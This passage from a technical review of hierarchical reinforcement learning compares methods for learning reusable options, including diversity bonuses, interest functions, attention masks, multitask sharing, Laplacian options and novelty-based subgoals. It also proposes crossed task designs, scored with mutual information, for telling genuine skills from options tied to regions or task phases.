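### Remedies that make options different

Kamat and Precup reward options directly for behaving differently. With two options, the agent receives

$$(1 - \tau)\,R + \tau\,B(s),$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $B(s)$ measures how much the options' action probabilities differ in state $s$, and $\tau$ sets the weight of this bonus. They also train options to stop where the difference is larger than usual, so that the selector gets to choose when the choice matters most. On simulated robots, this kept both options in use and gave better results than option-critic, although learning was slower at first because both options needed training.

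The bonus rewards options for behaving differently in the same state, which should make them less likely to divide the states by region. But if the key is directly below the agent, the only good move is down, and the options can earn a large bonus there only if at least one of them tends to do something else. The bonus therefore does not ensure that the options are competent there, let alone elsewhere.

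Interest functions divide the work by state instead. Khetarpal and colleagues give each option a learned function $I_o(s)$, a softer version of an initiation set, which changes the selector's probabilities to

$$\mu_I(o \mid s) \propto I_o(s)\,\mu(o \mid s).$$

If the selector gives the blue and orange options equal probability in the left room, and their interest values there are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks blue 90% of the time. Training raises an option's interest in states where choosing it leads to a good return, so it still optimizes the return of the current task.

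In four rooms, this produced options with clear preferences for different regions, and the agent reached the goal roughly 100 steps sooner than option-critic. Khetarpal and colleagues had fixed the selector to choose evenly at random, so the agent could use only the interest functions to avoid an option where that option did badly. A map of interests therefore shows which option to choose in each place, and the same explanations could apply to it as to the colours in the grid.

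In Chunduru and Precup's attention method, each option has a learned mask that multiplies every input by a number between 0 and 1 before the option receives it. A penalty applies if the masks of different options are alike. In their four-room grid, the input was a list with one entry per cell, so each mask had one number per cell. An option whose mask was zero throughout the north-east room received no information about the agent's position in that room. The penalty therefore favoured options tied to particular regions, and the agent did use its four options in different areas, for 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time.

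Region-bound options did not always help. When Chunduru and Precup assigned one room to each option by hand, the agent learned more slowly than an option-critic agent, probably because it had no second option to fall back on in any room. With eight options and learned masks, the agent failed to learn in the time allowed in some runs.

Masks can also separate options by object, if the input describes objects. In Seaquest, Chunduru and Precup applied masks to features that a network had extracted from the screen. One option seemed to respond to fish and divers near the middle, and the other to the oxygen bar and to objects entering at the edges. These objects also occupy different parts of the screen, so it is unclear whether the masks separate the options by object or by region.

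*Factored State Abstraction for Option Learning* (Abdulhai, 2021) goes further and limits which parts of a network each option can use. In the version for a key-and-door task, the network has four small modules, and each of the three options uses a fixed set of three modules. This selects for options that need only part of the available information. After training, one option fetched the key, one opened the door and one went to the goal. The method's average final reward was 0.87, compared with 0.55 for option-critic and 0.04 for a flat agent.

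That result is closest to the blue and orange example. The layout changed in every episode, so an option that had memorised a route through one room would not have done well. But the agent always had to reach the key, the door and the goal in that order, so each option could still be tied to one phase of the task. Abdulhai left transfer to other tasks for future work.

### Counting what state abstraction saves

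Abdulhai argues for giving options less information with a count of possible policies. Take a key-and-door maze with 16 states and four actions. A flat agent that settles on one action per state has $4^{16}$ possible policies, or about 4.3 billion. With three options that all cover the whole maze, there are 12 combinations of option and action in each state, which makes $12^{16}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$. But if the three options only have to deal with eight, three and four states, the count is

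$$4^8 + 4^3 + 4^4 = 65{,}536 + 64 + 256 = 65{,}856.$$

By this count, ordinary options make the search about 43 million times larger than a flat agent's, and options with restricted inputs make it about 65,000 times smaller.

The large number includes many combinations that yield the same behaviour. It equals $4^{16} \times 3^{16}$, and $3^{16}$ is the number of ways to label the 16 states with three options without changing any action. Every flat policy therefore appears about 43 million times, so a random combination is as likely to solve the maze as a random flat policy. Liu and Jing's agents did better with more options, which suggests that the number of combinations does not determine how hard learning is.

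The small number has a different problem, because it adds the three counts together. Adding is correct if the agent can search for each option's policy separately. If it has to find all three at once, the counts multiply to $4^{15}$, or about 1.1 billion. The three options cover only 15 of the 16 states, and including the missing one makes the total $4^{16}$, the same as the flat agent's. So the saving comes from judging each option separately. A programmer who specifies the subtasks can make this possible by giving each subtask its own measure of success. An agent whose only reward is at the goal can't easily tell whether it failed because of the key option or the door option, and it also has to discover which states each option needs.

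Abdulhai's experiments provide better evidence for restricting inputs. In a task with one true goal among several false ones, the method outperformed option-critic by a wider margin as the number of possible goals rose from two to 25. In a robot-arm task where every input mattered, the two performed about the same. Leaving out irrelevant information seems to help, but how much depends on how much of the input is irrelevant.

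### Reuse after the task changed

Researchers have also tested several of these methods by changing the task partway through training, as Bacon and colleagues did when they moved the goal for option-critic. Kamat and Precup raised a hurdle in front of a running robot, moved a slippery block in front of a hopping one, and removed the more visited of two goals in a T-shaped maze. Their agent eventually outperformed option-critic in all three tests, though option-critic recovered better at first in the maze. Every part of the agent could keep learning after the change, so these results show that it adapted faster, but they do not show that the old options still worked.

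Khetarpal and colleagues ran a similar test in a T-shaped maze and examined the options as well as the score. Two options with interest functions learned to prefer different regions. After the more visited goal disappeared, the agent lost less performance than option-critic or a flat agent, and eventually recovered fully. The options were both regional and reused. They can be both because every route to either goal starts at the foot of the T, so an option for that part of the maze is useful whichever goal remains. However, the interest functions shifted after the change, so the regions were not fixed.

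Two further tests by Khetarpal and colleagues come closer to showing skills. In one, an agent had to find a red box placed at random in a room. One option turned to scan the room, and the other walked to the box once it was in view. When the box was changed to blue, the agent still used the first option mainly for turning and the second for moving forward, and it adapted faster than the alternatives. Kamat and Precup's diversity method also divided scanning and walking between options in this kind of room. Because the box's position is random, the options are unlikely to be tied to particular regions, although scanning usually comes before walking.

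In the other, a simulated cheetah was rewarded first for running forward and then for running backward. At the end, one option still ran forward and the other ran backward, whereas both of option-critic's options ran backward. The forward option preserved an ability that the new task did not reward. But during the first task, both options had moved forward, one by dragging its limbs and the other by hopping, so the backward option was mostly learned during the second task.

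Chunduru and Precup held more of the agent fixed. They trained agents for 30,000 episodes in the four-rooms environment, froze the main body of the network, and then either moved the goal or blocked a doorway. The output layers and attention masks could still learn, so the options themselves were not frozen. The agent with attention recovered faster than option-critic, which in several runs never recovered from the blocked doorway. The attention agent kept using its options in the same areas as before, while option-critic largely relearned its options from scratch.

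Chunduru and Precup suggest that only one option had to reverse its direction when the doorway was blocked. If so, that option still applied in the same room but needed a new policy, and the agent could reuse the other options because their part of the route had not changed.

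## Options learned from many tasks, environment structure or selected features

When an agent trains on many tasks, an option that suits only one is of little use in the others, so the reward favours some kinds of reuse. Other methods train options without the task reward, using the structure of the environment or a few selected features instead. How far an option can be reused depends largely on what varied during training and what the option receives as input.

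### Sharing options across tasks

Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, gave every task the same set of options but trained a new selector for each one. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random and give the selector random parameters.
2. Hold the options fixed and train only the selector, until it is close to the best that these options allow.
3. Train the selector and the options together for a short time.
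4. Discard the selector, keep the options, and draw another task.

By this standard, an option is good if a new selector can quickly learn to use it. The second step changes what the options learn. If there are two possible destinations and the selector still chooses at random, both options do best by going to the midpoint. Once the selector has learned which destination is correct, the options do better by going to different destinations.

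Frans and colleagues tested this in a task where the agent sees two randomly placed points but does not know which one gives a reward. After training, one option moved towards the first point and the other towards the second. A flat agent trained on the same tasks always went to the same point and so earned about half the reward. Because the points moved from task to task, each option had to respond to the position of its target rather than go to a fixed region, just as a skill for fetching a key would respond to the key's position.

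Two further experiments reused options in tasks unlike those in training. A simulated humanoid had learned to walk forwards upright in some tasks and to crawl backwards under an obstacle in others. The new task required it to walk, turn around and then crawl. With the learned options it scored 14,333, compared with 6,055 for a flat policy transferred from the same training tasks and −643 for a single policy without transfer. Crawling had filled whole episodes in training but followed walking here, so the humanoid could use it without starting it at the beginning of an episode.

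In the other experiment, a four-legged robot had learned to walk to the top or the right edge of an open area. Frans and colleagues then put it in an obstacle course with walls and an enemy that knocked it back, and trained only the selector. The robot scored 193, while a flat agent scored 0. Unlike the "move right" action in the grid, walking in a straight line takes a lot of coordination, because this robot's primitive actions move its joints. These options are good candidates for skills, although each ran for a fixed number of steps and so had no useful stopping point of its own.

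Training on many tasks encourages options to be reusable only across the features that vary between those tasks. In a four-room grid where only the goal moved, a new selector using the learned options mastered an unseen goal faster than a flat agent, but the options could still have been routes specific to that map. If blue trains on many versions of the two-room grid and only the goal moves, it can still memorise the left room. For blue to learn to respond to keys, the key's position must also vary between training tasks.

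Sharing options exactly can also stop them from improving. *Multitask Soft Option Learning* (Igl, Gambardella and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose two options have both learned to go to point A, although B is the correct target in some tasks. In tasks where A is correct, the agent uses both options equally often. Shifting the second option towards B would make it miss A before it could reach B. The average reward would fall at first, so the option keeps going to A.

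Their remedy is to give each option one shared version and a separate version for each task. If $p(a \mid s,o)$ is the shared policy of option $o$ and $q_i(a \mid s,o)$ its policy in task $i$, the agent's reward for an action becomes

$$r_i(s,a) - \beta \ln \frac{q_i(a \mid s,o)}{p(a \mid s,o)},$$

with similar penalties for departing from the shared stopping rule and from an even choice among options. Suppose the shared version of blue moves right in some cell with probability 0.1, and the version in one task does so with probability 0.9. Each such move then costs $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. The task will pay this only if moving right earns enough extra reward. Tasks with target B can now change their own version of the second option without harming the others, while the shared version moves towards the average of all of them.

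Igl and colleagues report that this method significantly outperformed both hierarchical and flat methods on transfer tasks. But an agent that can retrain an option for each new task may succeed even if the shared version doesn't work well there. The penalty helps to show how much of the shared option was reused in a new task, since it stays near zero when the agent uses the option almost unchanged and is large when the agent has mostly learned something new.

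### Compressing recorded behaviour

Another way to find shared behaviour is to look for repeated stretches in recordings of tasks an agent has already solved. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the agent's observations, not its actions or rewards. The method first gives each frame one of $K$ labels. Frames that look alike tend to get the same label, and a penalty discourages frequent label changes. The method then compresses the label sequences into a grammar. If the recordings contain "key, door, goal" and "key, door, key, door, goal", the pair "key, door" gets its own symbol because it occurs more than once.

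Repetition across recordings is a reasonable sign of reuse, but the labels depend on appearance. If the two rooms of the grid had different floors, the method might well label each room separately. Harvey and colleagues criticise an earlier method, CompILE, for producing redundant skills centred on locations. Their own method gave the same label to different ways of approaching an object, such as collecting wood from different directions.

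They also measured whether a label kept its meaning. The score compares each discovered segment with the true segment it matches, dividing the number of frames in both by the number in at least one of them. Labels can be matched to true skills separately in each episode or once for the whole dataset. Craftax, in the table below, is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

| Dataset | Score, labels matched per episode | Score, labels matched once |
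|---|---|---|
| Craftax, making a stone pickaxe in varying order | 63% | 56% |
| Minecraft, skills grouped into 14 types | 43% | 33% |
| Minecraft, all 44 skills | 49% | 12% |

In Craftax, a label mostly referred to the same behaviour across episodes. With all 44 Minecraft skills, the method found plausible segments within an episode but often labelled the same behaviour differently in the next, so someone who watched only one recording could easily mistake a label for a reusable skill.

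To turn labelled stretches of video into options, Harvey and colleagues trained a policy for each label by imitating recorded actions, along with rules for starting and stopping. In Craftax, an agent with these options and the grammar learned to make a wooden pickaxe almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps, while a flat agent never succeeded. This is weak evidence of transfer because making a wooden pickaxe was already part of the recorded stone-pickaxe task, so the agent could succeed by repeating the same behaviour at the same stage.

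### Inputs centred on the agent

In their 2007 work on portable options, Konidaris and Barto gave options inputs measured relative to the agent. They tested these options in Lightworld, a series of rooms with keys, locks and doors. The options received readings from 12 sensors, one for each type of object in each of four directions. A reading is 1 when the agent is on top of the object and falls to 0 at a distance of 20 tiles. If the reading falls linearly, a key four tiles below the agent gives 0.8 in any room of any map. Konidaris and Barto found that options with these inputs could be reused in new Lightworlds, and that they worked best alongside options learned in each task's own state space.

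An engineer had to choose those sensors. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo instead describe a state by the outcomes to expect from each possible sequence of $k$ actions. They first list the outcomes that matter in every task of a given kind, such as gaining a key. Two states in different tasks count as the same if all these expectations match.

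Vereecken and colleagues generated every task of a certain type on six-cell grids with up to two obstacles, which gave 660 tasks and 2,544 states. These states had only 370 different descriptions with sequences of six actions, and 217 with sequences of three. A policy for one description applies to every state that shares it. Shorter sequences give more states the same description but preserve less of what the agent needs to know.

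The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. In the two-room grid, the key is four moves and a pick-up away from the start, so it first appears in expectations about five-action sequences. With six actions to choose from, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ such sequences. If an option were limited to three actions, its expectations at the start could not include the key, and the selector would have to bring the agent closer first.

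Vereecken and colleagues learned options by solving a set of training tasks with a flat agent and then searching for the options most likely to have produced the recorded actions. They used 100 crafting tasks in 4 × 4 grids and tested the options on tasks not used to discover them. The options sped up learning for every $k$ from one to four. $k = 3$ worked best, and $k = 4$ may have done worse because the options needed more recordings to use the extra detail.

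In Lightworld, the options gave no benefit in tasks with two rooms and the largest benefit in tasks with five. In the five-room tasks, only options based on predicted outcomes had a positive average return, ahead of options that used Konidaris and Barto's sensors. Options learned in two-room tasks did almost as well in larger tasks as options learned in tasks of that size. This is good evidence for reuse in new layouts and longer tasks. However, Vereecken and colleagues supplied perfect predictions of the outcomes, which an agent would normally have to learn.

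How the agents used these options is harder to interpret. In one crafting task, Vereecken and colleagues compared 100 trained agents that had all made the head of a hammer first, then the handle, then the hammer. Nearly 60 of them used the same option on the first step, and another option ran mostly towards the end. These 100 paths alone suggest that the options were tied to particular phases of the task, but such options also helped in tasks with new layouts.

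The options did not receive the time or the agent's position as input, but their input could still depend on the stage of the task. For example, whether using a workbench produces a hammer head depends on whether the agent has already collected stone. Every task also required making the same hammer from the same parts. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the options are independent of place than that they are independent of stage.

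### Rewarding options for being distinguishable

Eysenbach and colleagues, in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019), left out the task reward altogether. A classifier learns to guess from the current state which option is running. If it gives the right option $o$ probability $q(o \mid s)$, and the agent picks that option with probability $p(o)$, the option receives

$$\ln q(o \mid s) - \ln p(o).$$

With two equally likely options, this reward is 0 when the classifier gives each option a probability of 1/2 and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when it gives the correct option a probability of 1. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump without being rewarded specifically for either.

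The same reward can easily produce options that are each tied to one region. If the blue option stays in the left room and the orange option spends as much time as possible in the right room, the classifier can identify the option from the agent's position alone. Unlike Kamat and Precup's diversity bonus, this reward depends on which states the options visit.

The options therefore depend partly on the classifier's input. If the input is only the agent's cell, the options will differ in where they take the agent. If it is only whether the agent has the key, one option can earn the reward by fetching the key and the other by leaving it alone. Fetching the key would be a candidate for a skill, but the designer would have chosen the relevant feature. A walking robot's state includes the positions and speeds of its joints, so the classifier can tell two options apart by gait alone.

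Lintunen and Machado describe a related method, variational intrinsic control, which makes options distinguishable by the states they end in. This should favour options that each end in a different place, like the goal-directed options of Harutyunyan and colleagues.

Options can also differ from one another without being useful. Chauhan, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Options to Tasks Using Option-Indexed Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, warn that even a few irrelevant options can slow the selector's learning considerably. Their agent had a library of 501 options for a crafting game, and did much better when it first retrieved the options that suited the objects in view than when it chose among all of them.

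### Chaining subgoals back from a goal

Konidaris and Barto's skill chaining works backwards from a known goal. It trains a classifier on each option's successes and failures to predict where that option can start. This starting region becomes the target of the next option, and the chain grows until it reaches the agent's starting point.

If this works, it should divide the route to one goal into modular parts. In the grid, the last option might take the agent from the right room to the goal, and the one before it might take the agent through the open door. Each option would be specific to one stretch of the route by design.

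If the goal moved to another cell of the right room, the last option would take the agent to the wrong place, but the earlier ones would still get it into the room. On a map with the door elsewhere, none of them could be expected to work. Agent-centred inputs might help the options run on that map, but would not by themselves make them stop in useful places.

### Following the slowest changes in the environment

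Laplacian options rely on which states follow one another. Treat each state as a point in a network, and let $w(s,s')$ measure how directly the agent's movements connect $s$ and $s'$. The method looks for functions $u$ that differ as little as possible between connected states, which means that they minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,s'} w(s,s')\,\bigl(u(s) - u(s')\bigr)^2.$$

Each function has a fixed norm and must be orthogonal to the ones before it. The solutions are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each state's total weight. The method discards the smoothest solution because it is constant and so can't distinguish between states.

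In a corridor of four cells, the next function takes the values −0.924, −0.383, 0.383 and 0.924 from left to right. Every remaining function $u_i$ gives rise to two options, one rewarded for increasing it and the other for decreasing it:

$$r^{i+} = u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t), \qquad r^{i-} = -\bigl(u_i(x_{t+n}) - u_i(x_t)\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ is the agent's observation at time $t$, and $n$ is the number of steps between the two observations. With $n = 1$, the first option receives about 0.54, 0.77 and 0.54 for three moves to the right. Moving back subtracts the same amounts, so the option cannot gain by moving back and forth.

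In the two-room grid, a state includes whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. The states fall into four groups of about 25: the left room without the key, the left room with the key, the left room with the door open, and the right room. There is only one way from each group to the next, so the smoothest useful function rises or falls along this sequence. An option that follows the function in the correct direction will pick up the key, open the door and enter the right room without receiving the task reward.

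Learning this behaviour from structure alone is impressive, but the structure belongs to one map. If the agent stores $u$ in a table, it has no values for a new map. A neural network will produce values for any image, but whether the option works on a new map depends on how well the network generalises.

Wayfarer (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) learns these functions from the screen while it plays Atari games. One network learns the functions, a second learns an option for each direction of each function, and a third chooses among 18 primitive actions and 10 options, using the game's reward. The options affect which screens the agent sees, and the new screens improve the functions.

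The slowest change on a screen may be something the agent cannot affect. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a road, the smoothest function at first followed the two slowest cars. To prevent this, Wayfarer also trains the network to infer the agent's actions from pairs of observations. The function then followed the player's vertical position, which gives one option for moving up and another for moving down.

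Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or long delays before rewards. They scaled scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. After 100 million frames, with three runs per game, the median score with options was 2.51 times the median without them. The mean was 1.21 times as high, and the mean of the middle half of the scores was 1.44 times as high. The differences between these ratios suggest that options helped much more in some games than in others.

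After 200 million frames, Wayfarer's median score in Montezuma's Revenge was 5,108, while two established flat agents, Rainbow and IQN, scored 0. In Beam Rider, it scored 5,168, while both flat agents scored more than 17,000. These results are strong evidence that options can help in hard games, but they don't test whether an option works in a place where it has not trained.

In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent favoured options soon after first reaching a room and later relied more on primitive actions. Lintunen and Machado suggest that options help the agent find a rough route, which it then refines into a more precise policy. Options may therefore have contributed much to a trained agent's score even if it now seldom uses them.

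Videos of its options need similar care, because Lintunen and Machado turned off stopping to show what the options had learned for exploration. This let one option in Private Eye navigate streets and parks for almost two minutes. In normal play, a running option has a 0.2 chance of stopping at every decision, so it lasts five decisions on average, or about a third of a second of play. It has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of continuing past 50 decisions, although the agent can choose it again after it stops.

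The best evidence that Wayfarer's options are skills is still that two of them kept moving the same way, including how they used ladders or ropes, in unseen rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. They also avoided deadly skulls there, without further learning and from several starting points. Lintunen and Machado took both options when training was only 0.4% complete.

To go beyond what Lintunen and Machado call anecdotal evidence, experimenters could test all ten options from several training runs, because two selected options may be the only two that worked. They would describe what each option does in the first room and write down the equivalent effect for each of the other 23 rooms of the level. They would then run the option in those rooms from random positions and count successes. They should also choose the checkpoint in advance, since the options keep changing and an ability present at 0.4%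 of training could later disappear.

The results would also need a baseline. An option can easily fit the description "moves right", because holding the joystick to the right moves the character that way in most places. An option that goes down a ladder or avoids a skull is more convincing if it does so more often than random play or a fixed joystick direction. These options might also transfer for a fairly simple reason. If a function mainly follows the character's horizontal position on the screen, increasing it means moving right in every room.

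### Subgoals that ignore most of the screen

Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris made the subgoals themselves depend on selected inputs. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (September 2026) describes their three-stage method, which creates an option when the agent encounters something unusually new.

First, the agent estimates the novelty of each state, which is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state it has seen $N$ times. If the newest state on a path, $s_N$, is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent compares it with familiar states from the same path. The size of the spike is

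$$\Delta = f(s_N) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(s_B^i),$$

where $f$ is estimated novelty and $s_B^1, \dots, s_B^M$ are the familiar states.

Next, it identifies which features caused the spike. In the simpler version, it replaces one feature of the new state with its value from a familiar state and measures how much the novelty falls. Suppose the agent picks up the key in the grid for the first time. The new state has a novelty of 1, and a state seen 100 times has a novelty of 0.1. Taking the key away lowers the novelty from 1 to about 0.1. Moving the agent to another cell barely lowers it, because the agent has never held the key there either. The agent therefore keeps the feature "has the key" and discards its position.

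Finally, it builds a classifier that checks only the features it kept. If $h(s)$ extracts them and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two sets of features differ, the subgoal is met when

$$\mathcal{D}\bigl(h(s_N), h(s)\bigr) < \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed threshold. The classifier both rewards the new option and tells it when to stop. In the example, this gives blue the subgoal "have the key" wherever the key is, which is much closer to a skill than "be in the bottom-left cell with the key and a closed door".

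Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in a key-and-door grid world, an image-based version of the taxi task, and Montezuma's Revenge, with five random seeds each. Their main hierarchical baseline discovered subgoals in the same way but required the whole image to match. The selective method had the best final score in all three environments. The whole-image method beat a flat novelty-seeking agent only in the key-and-door task.

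An agent explores for new subgoals only after reaching an old one, so worse options could lead to worse subgoals, which complicates this comparison. To separate the two effects, Bagaria and colleagues gave both methods the same set of new states in Montezuma's Revenge and turned off further discovery. Over four seeds, the selective method still reached a score of about 1,100, while the whole-image method stayed at 0, probably because the agent seldom matched a whole image closely enough to learn how to do it again.

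A classifier that ignores some features may still keep the wrong ones. Some classifiers responded to moving enemies, which the agent cannot control. Another required the agent to pick up a key with exactly one life left, so picking up the same key with two lives would not reach the subgoal, even though the number of lives doesn't affect how to fetch it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, one classifier fires whenever the player stands in a particular part of the screen, regardless of the room, the score, the number of lives or the enemies. Two features match in this game if the boxes around them overlap by more than 30% of their combined area, so matching depends partly on screen position. The classifier therefore represents a screen region, but the agent also reuses it from room to room, so representing a region does not always rule out representing a skill.

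A blue option that works only in the left room is limited in where it can run, whereas an option for this subgoal is limited in its destination. If it can bring the player to that part of the screen from many positions in many rooms, it has a consistent effect and meets most of the criteria for a skill within this game. But the examples show only that the classifier fires in several rooms, not whether the option brought the player to that part of the screen or could do so in an unseen room.

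The option's usefulness would also vary between rooms, since the same part of the screen might contain a ladder in one and nothing of interest in another. If a game scrolled as the player moved, that part of the screen would no longer correspond to a fixed place. The option might then learn to wait for the screen to move, or become useless.

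## Designing tasks that tell skills from regions and phases

Much of the ambiguity in these results comes from the training tasks rather than the learning methods. Better tasks can separate skills from options tied to a region or phase, and mutual information shows whether a set of tasks does so.

### Measuring the confound

Suppose that an open gap joins two rooms and that one of the outer walls contains a locked door. The agent has to fetch a key and then open the door. It has two options, blue and orange, and an observer notes which one is running when the agent picks up the key and when it opens the door. The mutual information between the option $O$ and some feature $X$ of the situation is

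$$I(O;X) = \sum_{o,x} p(o,x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o,x)}{p(o)\,p(x)},$$

where $p(o,x)$ is the share of notes that combine option $o$ with feature value $x$, and $p(o)$ and $p(x)$ are the shares of each alone. The result, in bits, is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the option. With two equally common options, it is 0 if the feature is no help in guessing the option and 1 if the feature settles it.

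If the key is always in the left room and the door always in the right, the observer sees blue on the left in half of the notes and orange on the right in the other half. The mutual information between option and room is then

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The calculation for behaviour uses the same numbers, with "fetching" in place of "left" and "opening" in place of "right". So the agent scores 1 bit for room and 1 bit for behaviour, whether its options are tied to regions or are skills.

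Suppose the task now places the key and the door independently, each in either room with equal probability. A region-bound agent still runs the blue option in the left room, so it scores 1 bit for room. But only half of its pick-ups now happen in that room, so each combination of option and behaviour has probability 1/4, every logarithm is $\log_2 1 = 0$, and the score for behaviour is 0. An agent with one skill for fetching and another for opening scores 0 for room and 1 bit for behaviour.

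Real agents will fall in between. One that follows the room 90% of the time scores about 0.53 bits for room. An agent that scores 0 for both features may still not be choosing at random. It might run the blue option when fetching in the left room or opening in the right room, and orange otherwise. Neither room nor behaviour alone would then predict the option, but the two together would determine it. Small samples also push scores upward. With four options, eight kinds of situation and 100 notes, an agent that picks options at random would score roughly 0.15 bits, so it helps to compare each score with the score you get after shuffling the option labels.

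### Separating behaviour from stage

Independent placement doesn't distinguish phase-bound options from skills. The agent always fetches before it opens, so an agent that uses the blue option for the first half of the task and the orange option for the second scores 0 for room and 1 for behaviour, the same as an agent with skills.

A second key and a second door, which appear once the first door is open, help with this. If the agent can carry only one key, and each key works only once, it has to fetch, open, fetch and open again. Call the first two of these jobs early and the last two late. Each of the four objects can be in either room, which gives $2^4 = 16$ layouts. Together they cover all eight combinations of behaviour, place and stage, and each combination occurs in half of the layouts. This is a crossed task design, and the three readings of the options predict different choices in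 it:

| Behaviour | Place | Stage | If options are skills | If region-bound | If phase-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Left | Early | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Fetch | Left | Late | Blue | Blue | Orange |
| Fetch | Right | Early | Blue | Orange | Blue |
| Fetch | Right | Late | Blue | Orange | Orange |
| Open | Left | Early | Orange | Blue | Blue |
| Open | Left | Late | Orange | Blue | Orange |
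| Open | Right | Early | Orange | Orange | Blue |
| Open | Right | Late | Orange | Orange | Orange |

When the key is on the left and the door is on the right, the one-key task covers only the top and bottom rows, where all three predictions agree. Moving the key and the door independently adds the rows in which the agent fetches the key early on the right or opens the door late on the left. Those rows can identify an agent whose options are tied to regions, but they can't separate skills from options tied to phases, because the predictions for those two still match.

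The table has no column for a selector that merely avoids options where they fail, because its choices would depend on chance during training. The way the options divide the eight combinations should therefore vary between agents trained with different random seeds.

The late part of an episode in these tasks still differs from the early part in two ways, because many steps have passed and a door is open. Some tasks should therefore start with the first door already open and require the agent to fetch a key from the first step.

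Two-key tasks also alternate strictly between fetching a key and opening a door, so an agent that changes option whenever it finishes a job would match the predictions for skills in every row. Starting some tasks with the agent already holding a key puts opening first, and letting it carry several keys allows it to fetch two before opening a door. The agent will always need a key before it can open a locked door, so no design can remove the order entirely.

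### Holding combinations out of training

An agent trained on all eight combinations may have learned each one separately. Blue could contain one set of routes to keys on the left and another to keys on the right, and still score 1 bit for behaviour and 0 for room. Some combinations should appear only in testing to rule this out.

Suppose the agent trains only on the four layouts in which both keys are on the left, and then has to fetch a key on the right. If blue is a skill for fetching, the selector should pick it at both stages, and blue should get the key. If the options are tied to regions, orange will take over at the gap. Orange has opened doors in the right room but has never picked up a key there, so the agent should do much worse than it does with keys on the left.

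A phase-bound agent will use blue for the first key and orange for the second. Both options have fetched keys before, but only on the left, so their success depends on whether they learned to head for the key or to follow fixed routes. An agent with a good fetching option could also fail because its selector habitually picks orange. Forced execution, which runs blue regardless of the selector's choice, can show whether the option or the selector is at fault.

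If all fetching on the right is held out, the agent fetches only on the left in training but opens doors in both rooms, so behaviour and room again share about 0.31 bits. A different split avoids this. The agent trains with the first key on the left, the first door on the right, the second key on the right and the second door on the left, and is tested on the mirror image. Any two of behaviour, place and stage are then independent in training, yet all four jobs in the test are new combinations of the three. If the options are skills, their order in the test should be blue, orange, blue, orange. If they are bound to regions, it should be orange, blue, blue, orange, and if they are bound to phases, blue, blue, orange, orange. This split is good for identifying what the selector responds to, but it is a weaker test of reuse because the agent has already fetched a key in both rooms.

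Held-out combinations need a baseline too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the platform game of that name, researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the result doesn't show that it had partly learned to find coins.

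### Further choices in the design

Rooms often differ in appearance as well as position. If the left room has a grey floor and the right room a white one, an option that responds to floor colour will look as if it is tied to a region. Swapping the floor colours while leaving the walls, key and door in place shows whether the option depends on colour or position.

The tasks need to vary layout separately from appearance. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* gives the example of an agent that learns the positions and headings in a room from which it can interact with a door. This knowledge is no use in a room with a different layout, but a test that only repainted the door would not reveal this. The size of a layout change is also hard to judge by eye, because nearby cells in a grid may call for different behaviour, as *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in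 Reinforcement Learning* points out. Moving a key by two cells can put it on the other side of a wall and require an entirely different route.

Some keys should also lie in cells from which the agent has to open a door in another task. If keys always lie in corners and the agent always opens doors from the middle of a wall, "fetch the key" and "go to the corner" describe the same behaviour, even if both rooms contain both objects. If the positions overlap, an option tied to a shared cell would do the same thing in both tasks, and would be wrong in one of them.

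The number of options affects what the scores mean. With two behaviours and two rooms, an agent with four options might use one for each pairing. It would score 1 bit for behaviour, like an agent with skills, although none of its options works in both rooms. It would also score 1 bit for room, which shows that its options depend on the room. With fewer options than behaviours, at least one option has to cover several, and experimenters can check whether those behaviours share a room, a stage or similar movements. Setting the number of options equal to the number of behaviours gives the method part of the answer. Harvey and colleagues did this for every method they compared. They also found that their own method worked best with the correct number and got worse only gradually when the number was too high. A division by behaviour is more convincing if it appears with two, four and eight options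 than if it appears only with two.

The tasks should also make reuse worth learning. An agent can memorise 16 fixed layouts, so we could conclude little about the learning method if we found no skills there. If the keys can lie in any of the 50 floor cells and the doors can replace any of the 30 sections of outer wall, there are about 2.2 million layouts, and learning to respond to keys and doors becomes much easier than memorising routes. Klissarov and colleagues expect hierarchy to help most in long tasks with many goals that overlap in structure. They warn that hierarchy may not help even in a complex environment if the environment has no repeated structure.

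### When varied training creates the skill

Experimenters can use crossed tasks to test whether the original training produced skills, or whether a method can produce skills when the tasks require them. To answer the first question, they must use the crossed tasks only for testing. If they also train on those tasks, any skills they find may have come from the added variety rather than the original training.

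Experiments with flat agents provide good evidence of this risk. In the CoinRun experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end learned to run to the end of the level, and typically ignored a coin in the middle. But when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. Testing that second agent would give the wrong idea of what agents learn from the standard game.

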